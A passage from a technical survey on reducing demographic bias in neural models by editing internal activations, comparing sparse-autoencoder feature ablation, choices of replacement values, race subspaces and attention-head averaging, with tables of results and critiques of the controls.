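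The table shows accuracy on the balanced test set, in per cent. The gender columns show how often the classifier's answer would be right if "nurse" meant "woman" and "professor" meant "man", so the ideal score in those columns is 50%. "Worst" is worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
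| No edit | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features off | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept words only | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| Neurons chosen with test labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Features chosen with test labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
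| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

After retraining, both classifiers did about as well as ones trained on balanced data, although their own training data included no male nurses or female professors. Choosing the features by reading them by hand worked about as well as choosing them automatically with labels from the balanced set, and such labels would often not exist in practice. Using ordinary neurons instead of features worked much worse, even with those labels, because the neurons that mattered most for gender also helped to identify the profession.

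Retraining matters more than the paper's emphasis on features might suggest. In Gemma, ablating features without retraining left accuracy at 76.0%, well below the 90.2% of a much simpler method, which trains a classifier only on each biography's similarity to 20 words, such as *hospital* and *dissertation*. To use that method, someone has to think of the right words for the task, rather than recognise the wrong features as in SHIFT.

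### Would deleting the pronouns have been enough?

The test may also be too easy. Many of the 67 features in Pythia detect gendered pronouns or names, so critics asked whether SHIFT had done anything that a list of words could not. They ablated only the 10 features at the embedding layer, where each token's vector does not yet include information from neighbouring tokens. This gave 85.6% accuracy on profession and 72.3% in the worst group, nearly as good as ablating all 55 features. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. Karvonen and colleagues report similar results, with 86% for the embedding features alone and 88% for the full set.

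The critics then tried the task without autoencoders. They deleted pronouns, possessives and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and trained an ordinary classifier on an early layer of Pythia. It predicted profession with 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. A classifier trained on the later layer that Marks and colleagues had used reached only 86.5%. With another model, a classifier trained on the averaged embeddings reached 92.7%, so the task hardly needs a language model.

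This is compatible with the evidence that classifiers can be trained to detect gender in resumes with the names and pronouns deleted. Here the classifier was instead learning to separate professors from nurses, and once the pronouns were gone, words about teaching and patients made that easier than subtle signs of gender did.

According to a reply to the critics, their comparison is fair, but the experiment was still a real test, because the ablation could have left enough gender information in the activations for the retrained classifier to find it again. That did not happen, so the experiment shows that SHIFT can work as intended, but not that it beats simpler methods. SHIFT might not succeed where deleting words fails, according to the reply, since it may have worked here only because it amounted to deleting words. The 84% from features beyond the embedding layer is some evidence that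 SHIFT did more than that, but the evidence is weak because worst-group accuracy was much lower.

SHIFT has one clear advantage over deleting words, which is that people who read the most influential features may discover a shortcut nobody suspected. Deleting words requires knowing beforehand which attribute is causing the problem. To test this advantage fairly, researchers could hide an unfamiliar shortcut in the data and see whether people reading the features find it.

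### Turning SHIFT into a benchmark

Karvonen and colleagues automated the procedure to compare sparse autoencoders with each other. In their spurious correlation removal test, they train a classifier on one-sided data, rank the features with the $I_j$ formula, and set the top ones to zero. The ranking uses either the biased classifier, with a language model to filter out features related to the task, or a separate probe for the unwanted attribute. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

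$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}} ,$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{abl}}$ are the classifier's accuracies before and after the ablation and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of one trained directly on the desired label. The Pythia result for SHIFT without retraining would score $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9) \approx 0.86$.

Besides professions and gender, the tests covered Amazon reviews, labelled by product category and by whether the review is positive. Newer types of autoencoder did clearly better than the standard one. On Pythia, a single autoencoder that keeps only the $k$ largest features reached 90% accuracy, compared with 88% for the whole set of standard autoencoders in the original experiment.

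The benchmark measures how well an autoencoder separates two concepts, so a high score does not always mean that gender bias fell. The biased classifiers built on Gemma had mostly learned profession rather than gender, so for these classifiers the researchers reversed the task and ablated features linked to profession to improve the classification of gender. For professors and nurses, the best ablation raised accuracy on gender from 64% to 83% and lowered accuracy on profession from 86% to 65%. Technical settings, such as how many biographies the classifier processed at a time, partly determined which of the two it learned.

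Their other test, targeted probe perturbation, does not need two correlated labels. They train one probe for each of several classes, such as professions, then ablate the features selected for class $i$ and record the drop in accuracy of the probe for class $j$:

$$D_{ij} = A_j - A_{ij} .$$

If the features are specific, $D_{ii}$ is large and $D_{ij}$ is close to zero for every other class $j$. The test's score compares $D_{ii}$ with the $D_{ij}$ values. The test is also useful for checking a gender edit, with race, age and profession as the other classes.

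Researchers still use spurious correlation removal to judge new autoencoders. It is one of the autoencoder tests in *SAEBench* (2025), and *Aligned Training* (2026) uses it to compare a new training method with the standard one. The new method did better on Pythia-160M at every level of sparsity, but slightly worse on Gemma when few features were active.

### DeBiasLens

*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) applies feature selection to models that handle images and text. Its method, DeBiasLens, trains a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of an image or text encoder. For images, it uses FairFace, a large collection of face photographs. The autoencoder is trained without labels for gender, age or race, but the method uses such labels afterwards to choose the features.

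The selection rule looks for features that are active for nearly everyone in one group and not in the others. Let $E_g$ be the set of features that are non-zero for at least 90% of the images in group $g$. The candidates for that group are

$$N_g = E_g \setminus \bigcup_{h \neq g} E_h ,$$

that is, the features in $E_g$ that do not also meet the 90% threshold for another group. DeBiasLens takes the candidate with the highest average value in each group and sets it to zero. It then blends the rebuilt activation with the original, usually at 60% to 40%.

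An and colleagues tested this on CLIP, a model that ranks images by how well they match a text. They measured skew among the top 1,000 images and multiplied it by 100. Editing the text encoder lowered gender skew from 21.9 to 7.1 for queries with adjectives and from 33.5 to 16.2 for occupations. All four earlier methods in their comparison did worse on adjectives, but two did better on occupations. Editing CLIP's image encoder had less effect, and none for queries about activities.

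A control experiment on the image encoder makes the gender result hard to interpret. The researchers switched off either random features or the ones selected for each attribute, and used the rebuilt activation without any blending:

| Skew (× 100) | Random features | Gender features | Age features | Race features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 10.6 | 10.5 | 9.2 | 11.3 |
| Age | 90.1 | 89.9 | 72.7 | 87.8 |
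| Race | 57.6 | 56.8 | 63.0 | 43.5 |

The selected features clearly matter for age and race, but for gender they did no better than random ones. Gender skew was 18.8 without any edit, so nearly all of the reduction in skew came from passing the activation through the autoencoder, which loses information of every kind. At this strength, accuracy on an easy ten-class image test also fell from 99.5% to 59.1%. Blending at 60% kept accuracy at 97.5%, but gender skew was nearly the same with the gender features off (13.9) as with random ones off (14.1).

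The age features reduced gender skew more than the gender features did. An and colleagues explain that 40% of the 25 age features also lean towards one gender, and that women and men are unevenly spread over the age groups in FairFace.

The effects spread further in InternVL2-8B, a larger model that answers questions about images. The researchers asked it questions that could not be answered from the image, so the right answer was "cannot be determined". Switching off gender features raised accuracy on gender questions from 83.8% to 86.7% and on age questions from 43.1% to 47.5%. Switching off age features instead gave 86.6% and 47.5%. At full strength, the two edits had identical results. An and colleagues conclude that effects in larger models spread across related attributes. Alternatively, the choice of features may have hardly mattered, and the autoencoder's losses may have made the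 model more cautious in general. A control with random features in this model would help to decide between these explanations.

The attribute can remain detectable even when skew falls. A classifier could still predict gender from the blended CLIP activations with 95.2% accuracy, compared with 95.9% before the edit.

### Working without attribute labels

Organisations often have no gender or race labels, and in some places they are not allowed to collect them. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses what people write about themselves. Its method, H-SAL, removes directions rather than sparse features from the activations, but it also has to find which ones are linked to the attribute.

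They worked with Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, where a classifier had to predict whether other users would rate an answer as helpful. Let $x_i$ be the activation for an answer and $h_i$ the embedding of its author's "About me" text, both centred on zero. The method computes a matrix of how the two vary together,

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i h_i^{\top} ,$$

and uses a singular value decomposition to find the $k$ directions in $x$ that vary most strongly with the profiles. With these directions as the columns of $U$, it replaces each activation by

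$$\hat{x} = (I - U U^{\top})\, x .$$

The profile is a proxy, and it works only if the part of it that is related to the answers is also related to the attribute. Shao and colleagues prove a bound that makes this more precise. Let $\rho_2$ be the strongest correlation between activations and profiles, and $\rho_3$ the strongest between profiles and the attribute. In the best case, where both involve the same part of the profile, the correlation between the attribute and the first direction found is at least

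$$\rho_2 \rho_3 - \sqrt{(1-\rho_2^2)(1-\rho_3^2)} .$$

If both correlations are 0.9, the third must be at least 0.62. If both are 0.7, the third may not be positive. The method can still work in that case, but only a test can show whether it does.

They tested it on four sites with three language models, and compared it with the same kind of erasure based on real labels and with removing 50 random directions. They measured the gap between groups in how often the classifier is right, combined over helpful and unhelpful answers. On Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, the gap between countries fell from 11.5 points to 2.0 with profiles and 3.4 with labels, but only to 10.8 when random directions were removed. Profiles and labels worked about equally well for users' reputation on the site. For users' activity level, labels worked much better on the English-language site, where the remaining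 gap was 3.6 points with labels and 6.5 with profiles.

The results were weakest for gender. Profiles lowered the gap from 11.6 to 10.4 on one site and from 9.9 to 9.5 on another, but raised it from 0.3 to 1.5 on Stack Overflow. The gender labels came from matching display names to lists of British baby names, and the smallest test set had only 376 answers, so small differences are weak evidence.

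H-SAL removed 50 directions, far more than the label-based method, and usually lowered accuracy more. In the country test on the mathematics site, for example, accuracy fell from 61.0% to 57.1% with H-SAL and to 60.9% with the label-based method. Profiles also mention degrees and jobs, which may be good evidence that someone's answer is helpful, and H-SAL has no way to keep this information while removing nationality. An organisation that uses H-SAL would still want labels for a small group of volunteers, since it can't check whether the gaps have closed without them.

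### Signs of a bad selection

The clearest sign that the selection has failed is that random features do as well as the selected ones, as with gender in CLIP. This comparison is fair only if the random features are active about as often as the selected ones. The control for SHIFT was weak in this respect. Fewer than half of the features in Pythia's autoencoders were active even once in a sample of 512 tokens, so turning off most of the 55 random features probably had no effect.

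Karvonen and colleagues found that even an autoencoder with random weights, which had learned nothing, did fairly well on targeted probe perturbation when no language model checked the features. About 9,000 of its features were active at once in a layer with only 2,304 units, so a selection of them could reproduce almost any direction without any feature having a meaning. Reports of a successful edit should therefore include the number of features active per input.

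Reading the selected features can reveal that they also respond to something besides the protected attribute. When An and colleagues trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, their "female" feature also responded to hairstyle. But Marks and colleagues noticed that their annotators often described a feature by its topic and overlooked its grammatical role, such as responding to plural nouns. An annotator who did this could label a pronoun feature "family life" and wrongly keep or remove it.

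A drop in worst-group accuracy suggests that the model also uses the selected units for the task. Switching off 43 neurons in Gemma lowered this accuracy from 18.2% to 5.6% and slightly increased the model's reliance on gender.

Sometimes part of the bias lies in the reconstruction error, which is the part of the activation that the autoencoder missed. Researchers can use attribution to score this error like a feature, but they cannot interpret it or edit it selectively. In Pythia it made up 1% to 15% of the variation in activations, depending on the layer. If much of the estimated effect on the decision comes from this error, editing even carefully chosen features will leave that part of the bias in place.

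## Choosing the value that replaces an activation

After choosing the features, an editor has to decide what value to give them. Suppose that a hiring model has a gender feature that averages 4.0 for men and 1.0 for women, and that 80% of applicants are men. The feature enters the score with a weight of 0.5, so it gives men an average advantage of $0.5 \times (4.0 - 1.0) = 1.5$ points. Replacing an applicant's value $z$ with $c$ changes the score by

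$$\Delta s = 0.5\,(c - z) .$$

The table shows the average change for five choices of $c$ in a hypothetical example. The feature is typically 2.0 on resumes with no sign of gender. Putting a woman's name on a man's resume lowers the feature from 4.0 to 1.0 on average, and the reverse change raises it by the same amount.

| Replacement value | Data needed | Group known at run time? | Men | Women | Everyone |
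|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | none | no | −2.0 | −0.5 | −1.7 |
| Overall mean (3.4) | ordinary inputs | no | −0.3 | +1.2 | 0 |
| Mean of the group means (2.5) | inputs with group labels | no | −0.75 | +0.75 | −0.45 |
| Typical value on neutral inputs (2.0) | inputs without the attribute | no | −1.0 | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| Value from a counterfactual input | a second version of each input | usually | −1.5 | +1.5 | −0.9 |

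The overall mean is $0.8 \times 4.0 + 0.2 \times 1.0 = 3.4$. The mean of the group means weights men and women equally, which gives $(4.0 + 1.0)/2 = 2.5$.

Zero, the two means and the neutral value are constants, so every applicant gets the same replacement. Any constant removes the whole 1.5-point advantage and makes this one feature useless for guessing gender. If the feature affected only this score, the applicants' ranking would also be the same whichever constant was used, and an employer who interviews the top 20 could use any of them. With a fixed pass mark, however, using zero would lead to many more rejections, while using the overall mean would leave the average score unchanged.

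A value copied from a counterfactual input still varies between inputs, and here it reverses the bias, leaving women 1.5 points ahead. Copying is a good way to test whether a feature affects the score, but to neutralise the feature, an editor could run each resume under both a man's and a woman's name and use the average of the two values, or run all the resumes under one shared name and copy the values from those runs.

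Replacing the activation with a constant also removes the variation within each group. Two men with values of 5.0 and 3.0 were one point apart because of this feature, and the edit removes that difference. If the feature also responded to leadership experience, the employer loses some information about that experience.

Shifting one group's values avoids this loss. In the example, the editor would add 3.0 to every woman's value and leave the men's unchanged. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, proved that among changes to one group's activations that use only a matrix multiplication and an added constant, a shift of this kind is the smallest that makes the two group averages equal. But this method requires each person's gender whenever the model runs, and two people with identical activations get different scores if their recorded genders differ. An employer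 may not have this information or be allowed to use it.

### Choosing the reference data

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that replacing an activation with its mean over a set of reference inputs deletes what varies across those inputs and keeps what they have in common. A mean over resumes therefore preserves the information that the input is a resume, which a mean over general web text would largely lose.

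The overall mean also depends on each group's share of the sample. If the share of women among applicants rose from 20% to 50%, the overall mean would fall from 3.4 to 2.5, and an employer who recalculated it every year would change everyone's score. The mean of the group means would stay at 2.5 as long as the group means didn't change. Calculating it requires group labels for the sample, but not for later applicants.

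Computing the replacement value from neutral inputs requires no labels. For example, SEM, a method for vision-language models, uses the median over neutral prompts. Truly neutral inputs are hard to find, because a model may process a resume without a name much as it would process a man's. Someone with labels for a small sample can check where the neutral value lies between the group averages.

Neutral inputs are also useful for judging the edited model's answers. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' decisions with the blind decisions they made when race and gender were absent from the input. Instructions to ignore race and gender mostly reduced the differences between groups, but they moved the answers further from the blind ones and often changed how frequently the models said yes. An edit with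 a badly chosen constant can likewise equalise two groups at a level that neither the original model nor a blind one would have produced.

### Why some constants do more damage than others

In a real network, later layers combine the feature with thousands of others, and training has adjusted those layers to the values that normally occur. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion is the loss of information that later layers needed. Spoofing is the harm from the new value itself, which may make the network treat the input as a different one or may be inconsistent with the other activations in a way that never occurred in training.

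Replacing an activation with any constant deletes the same information, so any difference in damage between constants comes from spoofing, which is the effect of the inserted value on later layers. If men cluster around 4.0 on the gender feature and women around 1.0, setting it to 4.0 would make later layers process every applicant as a typical man. The overall mean of 3.4 would have nearly the same effect. The mean of the group means, 2.5, is equally far from both groups, but hardly any real applicant has that value, so later layers may respond to it unpredictably.

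Li and Janson searched for the constant that changes the model's predictions least:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big) \right] ,$$

where $M(x)$ is the original prediction for input $x$, $M(x; a)$ is the prediction with the component set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference. They tested it on GPT-2 small with sentences in which two named people go to a shop and one gives the other an apple. The model has to complete the sentence with the right name. They replaced the output of one component at a time, either an attention head (a part of a layer that gathers information from other positions in the input) or one of the blocks between the attention layers.

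For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the mean, and 17.7% as much as a value copied from a random other sentence, so most of the damage from using zero was avoidable. However, the constant that does the least damage may not be the best for reducing bias, because it preserves the original predictions, including the biased ones. In the hiring example, if damage is measured by squared differences, this constant is the overall mean of 3.4, which is weighted towards the majority's typical value.

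Other work on language models also gives reasons not to use zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary, since nothing in training makes it neutral. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), researchers cut a model down to the components needed for one task. They had to keep more components when they replaced the activations of the rest with zero than when they replaced them with their means.

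But using the mean doesn't always do less damage than using zero. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), which used small image classifiers, zero did significantly less damage. One possible reason is that many units in such networks are at or near zero for most images. Features in a sparse autoencoder are also at or near zero for most inputs, so zero is easier to justify for them than for an attention head. Zero still may not be neutral between the groups. In *NEAT*, setting "female" neurons to zero made GPT-2 treat women's biographies as men's.

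Researchers have tried two other replacements, both using values that the network actually produces. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) tests replacing each neuron's activation with its most common value. For a gender feature in a pool that is 80% male, this would probably be close to the men's average. Resampling copies the value from another input chosen at random. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that this averages the effects of the activations, whereas using the mean averages the activations themselves. If a later layer responds only when the feature exceeds 3.0, a mean of 2.5 never triggers it, but values drawn from random applicants trigger it about 80% of the time. Resampling would be hard to justify in hiring, since an applicant's score would depend on which value was drawn.

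Replacement values that each occur naturally can still form an unnatural combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with activations that all lie within a circle of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the circle, $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from its centre. They also measured how far activations depart from natural ones under three common kinds of edit in language models, including sparse autoencoder reconstructions. A departure is harmless if it does not affect later layers, but it can activate parts of the network that normal inputs do not.

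### What a counterfactual input should change

A counterfactual input keeps the grammar, length and most of the content of the original, so an activation copied from it is less likely to conflict with the network's other activations. Li and Janson consider this the best of the older methods when suitable pairs exist. It is easy to swap one name for another of the same length, but hard to produce the same chest X-ray for a patient of another age, and some tasks have no natural pairs.

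Someone also has to decide which other details should change along with the attribute. A counterfactual for Anna's resume could change only her name to Peter, or it could be the resume she would have had as a man. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) compares these two approaches for race, using TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables, to predict urinary tract infections in small children and reoffending by defendants in Florida. One set of counterfactuals changed only the recorded race. In the other, the language model Llama 3 8B also changed any details that it classified as dependent on race.

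The method took the difference between the activations for the original and counterfactual records and added a multiple of it to one layer, rather than copying values directly. The measure of bias was the average change in predicted probability between the two records of a pair.

With race-only pairs from the infection data, this measure fell by 0.154, but accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points. With race-only pairs from the reoffending data, the measure rose by 0.165 on the same task. Pairs written by the language model lowered the measure by 0.021 for infections and 0.046 for reoffending, with no significant loss of accuracy. Anderson and colleagues suspect that changing race alone produces unrealistic records, and that the edit therefore partly corrects for how unrealistic the records are instead of for race.

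That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because the sets also differed in size. The researchers also discarded any pair from the language model that conflicted with causal links they had estimated from the data, which left 271 of 398 pairs for infections and 2,853 of 3,696 for reoffending. An organisation that uses a language model to write counterfactuals should expect to reject many of them.

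### Averaging out race in admissions and hiring

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) contains the most direct comparison of averaging and zeroing for reducing bias. Nguyen and Tan asked two small language models, Gemma 2B Instruct and LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct, to accept or reject invented applicants. In the admissions task, each profile contained one of 20 universities, a name, a grade average, and the numbers of activities and strong recommendation letters. In the hiring task, it contained one of 40 jobs, a name, years of experience, a degree and the number of referrals from employees. They used 100 names for each of four groups (Asian, Black, Latino and White) and drew the qualifications at random, independently of the name.

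Their BiasScore shows how much the decision on the same qualifications varies with race:

$$\mathrm{BiasScore} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\big(\{ D(q_i, r) : r \in \text{four races} \}\big) ,$$

where $D(q_i, r)$ is 1 if the model accepts an applicant of race $r$ with qualifications $q_i$ and 0 if it does not, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the four decisions. A profile adds nothing if all four decisions agree, 43.3 if one differs and 50 if they split two against two. Gemma's score of 13.54 in admissions therefore means that the decision varied between the races for 27% to 31% of profiles. A model that rejects everyone scores a perfect zero, so Nguyen and Tan also report the change in the acceptance rate.

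Asking Gemma not to discriminate raised its score in admissions from 13.54 to 19.60 and cut acceptances by 25 percentage points. Several other instructions made it reject nearly everyone. The researchers then looked for a "race subspace", a set of directions in the activations that carries race. They used a method called distributed alignment search:

1. Take two profiles with different names and qualifications, a target $t$ and a source $s$.
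2. Ask the model about the target's qualifications under the source's name. Its answer is the one that a successful edit should produce.
3. Run the original target profile, but replace the part of its activation $H(t)$ that lies in a candidate subspace with the source's part:

$$H(t)' = P^{\perp} H(t) + P\,H(s) .$$

Here $P$ keeps only the part of an activation inside the subspace, and $P^{\perp}$ keeps only the rest.

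4. Adjust the subspace until the edited model's answers match the desired ones as often as possible.

The method uses counterfactual inputs to find the subspace, then an average to neutralise it. It worked best at the last token of the prompt, where swapping the subspace gave the desired answer in up to 85% of test pairs for Gemma in admissions and 84% in hiring, but in no more than 74% for LLaMA. The subspace was large, with 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 of LLaMA's 3,072, so it probably contained much information besides race.

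To reduce bias, Nguyen and Tan either replaced the race part with its average over applicants of all races ("race averaging") or removed it, which amounts to setting it to zero ("race projection"). Each profile appeared under all four races, so the overall mean and the mean of the group means should be nearly the same here. As controls, they averaged the whole activation ("full averaging") or removed a random 500-dimensional subspace ("random projection"). The results for Gemma were as follows, with acceptance rates in per cent:

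| Task | Edit | BiasScore | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | none | 13.54 | 58.00 | 49.75 | 51.75 | 62.00 |
| Admissions | race averaging | 5.75 | 59.50 | 62.75 | 61.75 | 57.50 |
| Admissions | race projection | 2.60 | 61.25 | 63.75 | 64.50 | 62.25 |
| Admissions | full averaging | 11.94 | 56.50 | 48.00 | 52.50 | 61.25 |
| Admissions | random projection | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
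| Hiring | none | 8.55 | 63.75 | 62.00 | 62.25 | 69.50 |
| Hiring | race averaging | 5.31 | 66.00 | 67.50 | 67.25 | 66.00 |
| Hiring | race projection | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hiring | full averaging | 29.30 | 44.50 | 37.25 | 47.00 | 33.50 |
| Hiring | random projection | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Projection worked better than averaging in admissions but was useless in hiring, where the model then rejected every applicant. Averaging worked in both tasks, lowering the BiasScore by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring, with small increases in acceptances. This fits Li and Janson's account, because replacing an activation with zero, as projection does, deletes the same information as replacing it with the average, and only the replacement value differs. Averaging overcorrected somewhat in admissions, where White applicants went from the highest acceptance rate to the lowest.

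Random projection shows that zeroing a quarter of the dimensions usually breaks the model, but the comparison lacks the fair control for race averaging, which would be averaging a random subspace of the same size. Full averaging gives every applicant in a batch the same activation at that point, yet Gemma's admissions decisions hardly changed, probably because later layers can still read the name and grades from earlier tokens. But then those layers can also recover race after a race edit, and it is unclear why averaging a quarter of the activation should reduce bias more than averaging all of it. Neither the BiasScore nor the acceptance rate shows whether better-qualified applicants still did better.

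LLaMA's results were worse. In admissions, averaging lowered the BiasScore from 14.20 to 9.58 and turned an advantage for Asian applicants into one for White applicants. In hiring, it raised the score from 26.79 to 37.84. The acceptance rate fell from 83.00% to 19.75% for Asian applicants and rose from 50.00% to 84.50% for White ones. With projection, the model again rejected everyone, and full averaging left the score at 25.01.

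Nguyen and Tan attribute these failures to LLaMA's weaker representation of race. The reversal might also mean that race affected the decision in opposite ways inside and outside the subspace. Setting the part of the activation inside the subspace to a constant would then remove the effect there and leave the opposing effect outside it.

A subspace found this way may also work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models that stayed inactive on ordinary test prompts. Three types of pathway caused visibly unusual activity in single units. For these types, 81% to 100% of the successful edits from distributed alignment search on a task about gendered pronouns relied mainly on the planted pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on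 such unusual activity. The rate was about 30% for one grammar task in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, but in that test the researchers had barred the search from the directions that carried the information. These results show that a high success rate for swaps can't establish how the model itself uses race, though they are not direct evidence against the race subspaces.

### Using the subspace on another task or prompt

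An edit would be much more useful if an organisation could learn it once and apply it everywhere. Nguyen and Tan tested this in Gemma by learning a subspace in one setting and using it in another. They varied the task, the prompt format (running text or a bulleted list), and whether the profile stated the applicant's race or only implied it through the name. The table shows BiasScores, with the percentage-point change in acceptance rate in brackets.

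| Learned on | Used on | No edit | Race averaging | Full averaging | Random projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| admissions | hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 (+4.3) | 20.67 (−38.1) | 3.95 (+5.7) |
| hiring | admissions | 11.91 | 8.32 (+0.4) | 10.87 (+1.1) | 13.32 (−36.8) |
| running text | list | 9.50 | 3.11 (−37.2) | 15.19 (−7.8) | 6.52 (+23.0) |
| list | running text | 10.94 | 6.44 (+2.1) | 7.31 (+4.8) | 11.99 (−42.3) |
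| race implied | race stated | 22.32 | 4.83 (+20.5) | 5.05 (+16.2) | 23.03 (−5.3) |
| race stated | race implied | 12.04 | 4.41 (+12.4) | 20.71 (−37.2) | 17.36 (−9.9) |

Nguyen and Tan count the transfer from admissions to hiring as a success. The BiasScore fell by 63%, but removing a random subspace also lowered it by 46%, with a similar change in acceptances. When they removed a random subspace one layer later, the model rejected every job applicant, so the effect of a projection is hard to predict.

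The edit failed when the format changed from running text to a list. The low BiasScore of 3.11 is misleading because acceptances fell from 41% to 4%. A subspace learned on lists worked moderately well on running text, but only slightly better than full averaging. When the prompt stated race openly, Gemma accepted 18.75% of White applicants and at least 57% of each other group before the edit. Race averaging raised the White rate to 68.75%, but full averaging had almost the same effect, so the race subspace contributed little. Race projection failed in all six tests, and neither edit transferred usefully in LLaMA. Averaging with the admissions subspace made LLaMA hire everyone.

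In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit with a different model and edit. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct how much to offer a seller for various products, and it suggested prices that averaged 0.59 standard deviations lower when the seller had a typically Black name. They then set to zero the neurons that mattered much more for Black names than for White ones. When they chose the neurons using the same prompt, the gap became 0.07 in the other direction. When they used prompts about other products, a gap of 0.20 remained, and when they used prompts from other contexts, such as finance and services, the remaining gap was 0.37.

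The cross-context edit also changed the fewest neurons, because the researchers kept only those they found in all nine other prompts. A smaller edit should have less effect, so not all of the remaining gap of 0.37 comes from differences between contexts. Even so, both studies give reason to repeat the bias tests whenever the task or even the layout of the prompt changes.

### Averaging attention heads in CLIP

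Replacing a component with its mean can also be used to locate bias rather than remove it. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* does this with a model that has 384 attention heads and assigned 25,416 photographs of people to 42 occupations. The researchers replaced each selected head's output with its average over all the photographs. They measured bias with Cramér's $V$, which here is the strength of the association between predicted occupation and gender among people with the same real occupation, from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association).

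Averaging four heads lowered $V$ from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.30% to 64.72%. As a control, the researchers ran ten trials in which they averaged four random heads from the same layers. $V$ stayed at 0.381 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002, so the drop depended on which heads were averaged.

The control doesn't remove all doubt, because the researchers tuned the thresholds for selecting heads on the same photographs. They tried 2,400 combinations and, among those that did not reduce accuracy, chose the one with the lowest $V$. They did no such search for the random heads. A test on new photographs would show how much of the small improvement is real.

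The changes for doctors were much larger than the average. Before the edit, the model labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses and 13.4% as doctors. Afterwards, the figures were 55.3% and 29.6%, while the results for male doctors hardly changed. But the model also labelled more nurses as doctors, and its accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points. A single head in the last layer accounted for 87% of the reduction in $V$ for doctors. The researchers conclude that replacing a head's output with its average is useful for diagnosis but does not make the classifier neutral, partly because it removes all variation in the head's output, not only the variation linked to gender.

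The same procedure hardly worked for age. Averaging three heads, including the one that had mattered most for gender, lowered $V$ for age from 0.224 to 0.222. For guards, the occupation with the strongest age bias, $V$ rose from 0.238 to 0.247.

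## Editing directions instead of single features

Editing single features works best when a few of them carry most of the attribute, but often hundreds of features each carry a little of it. Suppose an activation consists of 400 independent, normally distributed features, and women average 0.2 standard deviations higher than men on each. One feature alone gives an AUROC of 0.56 for guessing gender, close to chance, but the sum of all 400 gives 0.998. Fixing 100 of them at a constant only lowers the sum's AUROC to 0.993.

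Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, found much the same in CLIP, whose image embeddings have 512 numbers. They tested an earlier method, SFID, which ranks the numbers by how much they help a classifier to predict an attribute. It then replaces the top 100 with averages over images whose group the classifier is unsure of. They compared this with removing whole directions, which they found by training a linear probe, removing the directions it used, and repeating. New linear probes then tried to predict each attribute from the edited embeddings of FairFace photographs. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, with each column showing the edit aimed at that attribute:

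| Edit | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| 100 numbers replaced | 94.0 | 70.9 | 59.6 |
| 1 direction removed | 92.9 | 71.5 | 60.2 |
| 5 directions removed | 67.7 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| 10 directions removed | 59.3 | 19.1 | 29.6 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 14.3 | 11.1 |

Replacing a fifth of the numbers made almost no difference, while removing ten directions hid most of the attribute from a linear probe. However, removing directions for one attribute can also affect others. Removing ten directions for gender barely affected the probes for race and age, but removing ten for age also lowered accuracy on gender to 55.5% and on race to 30.8%.

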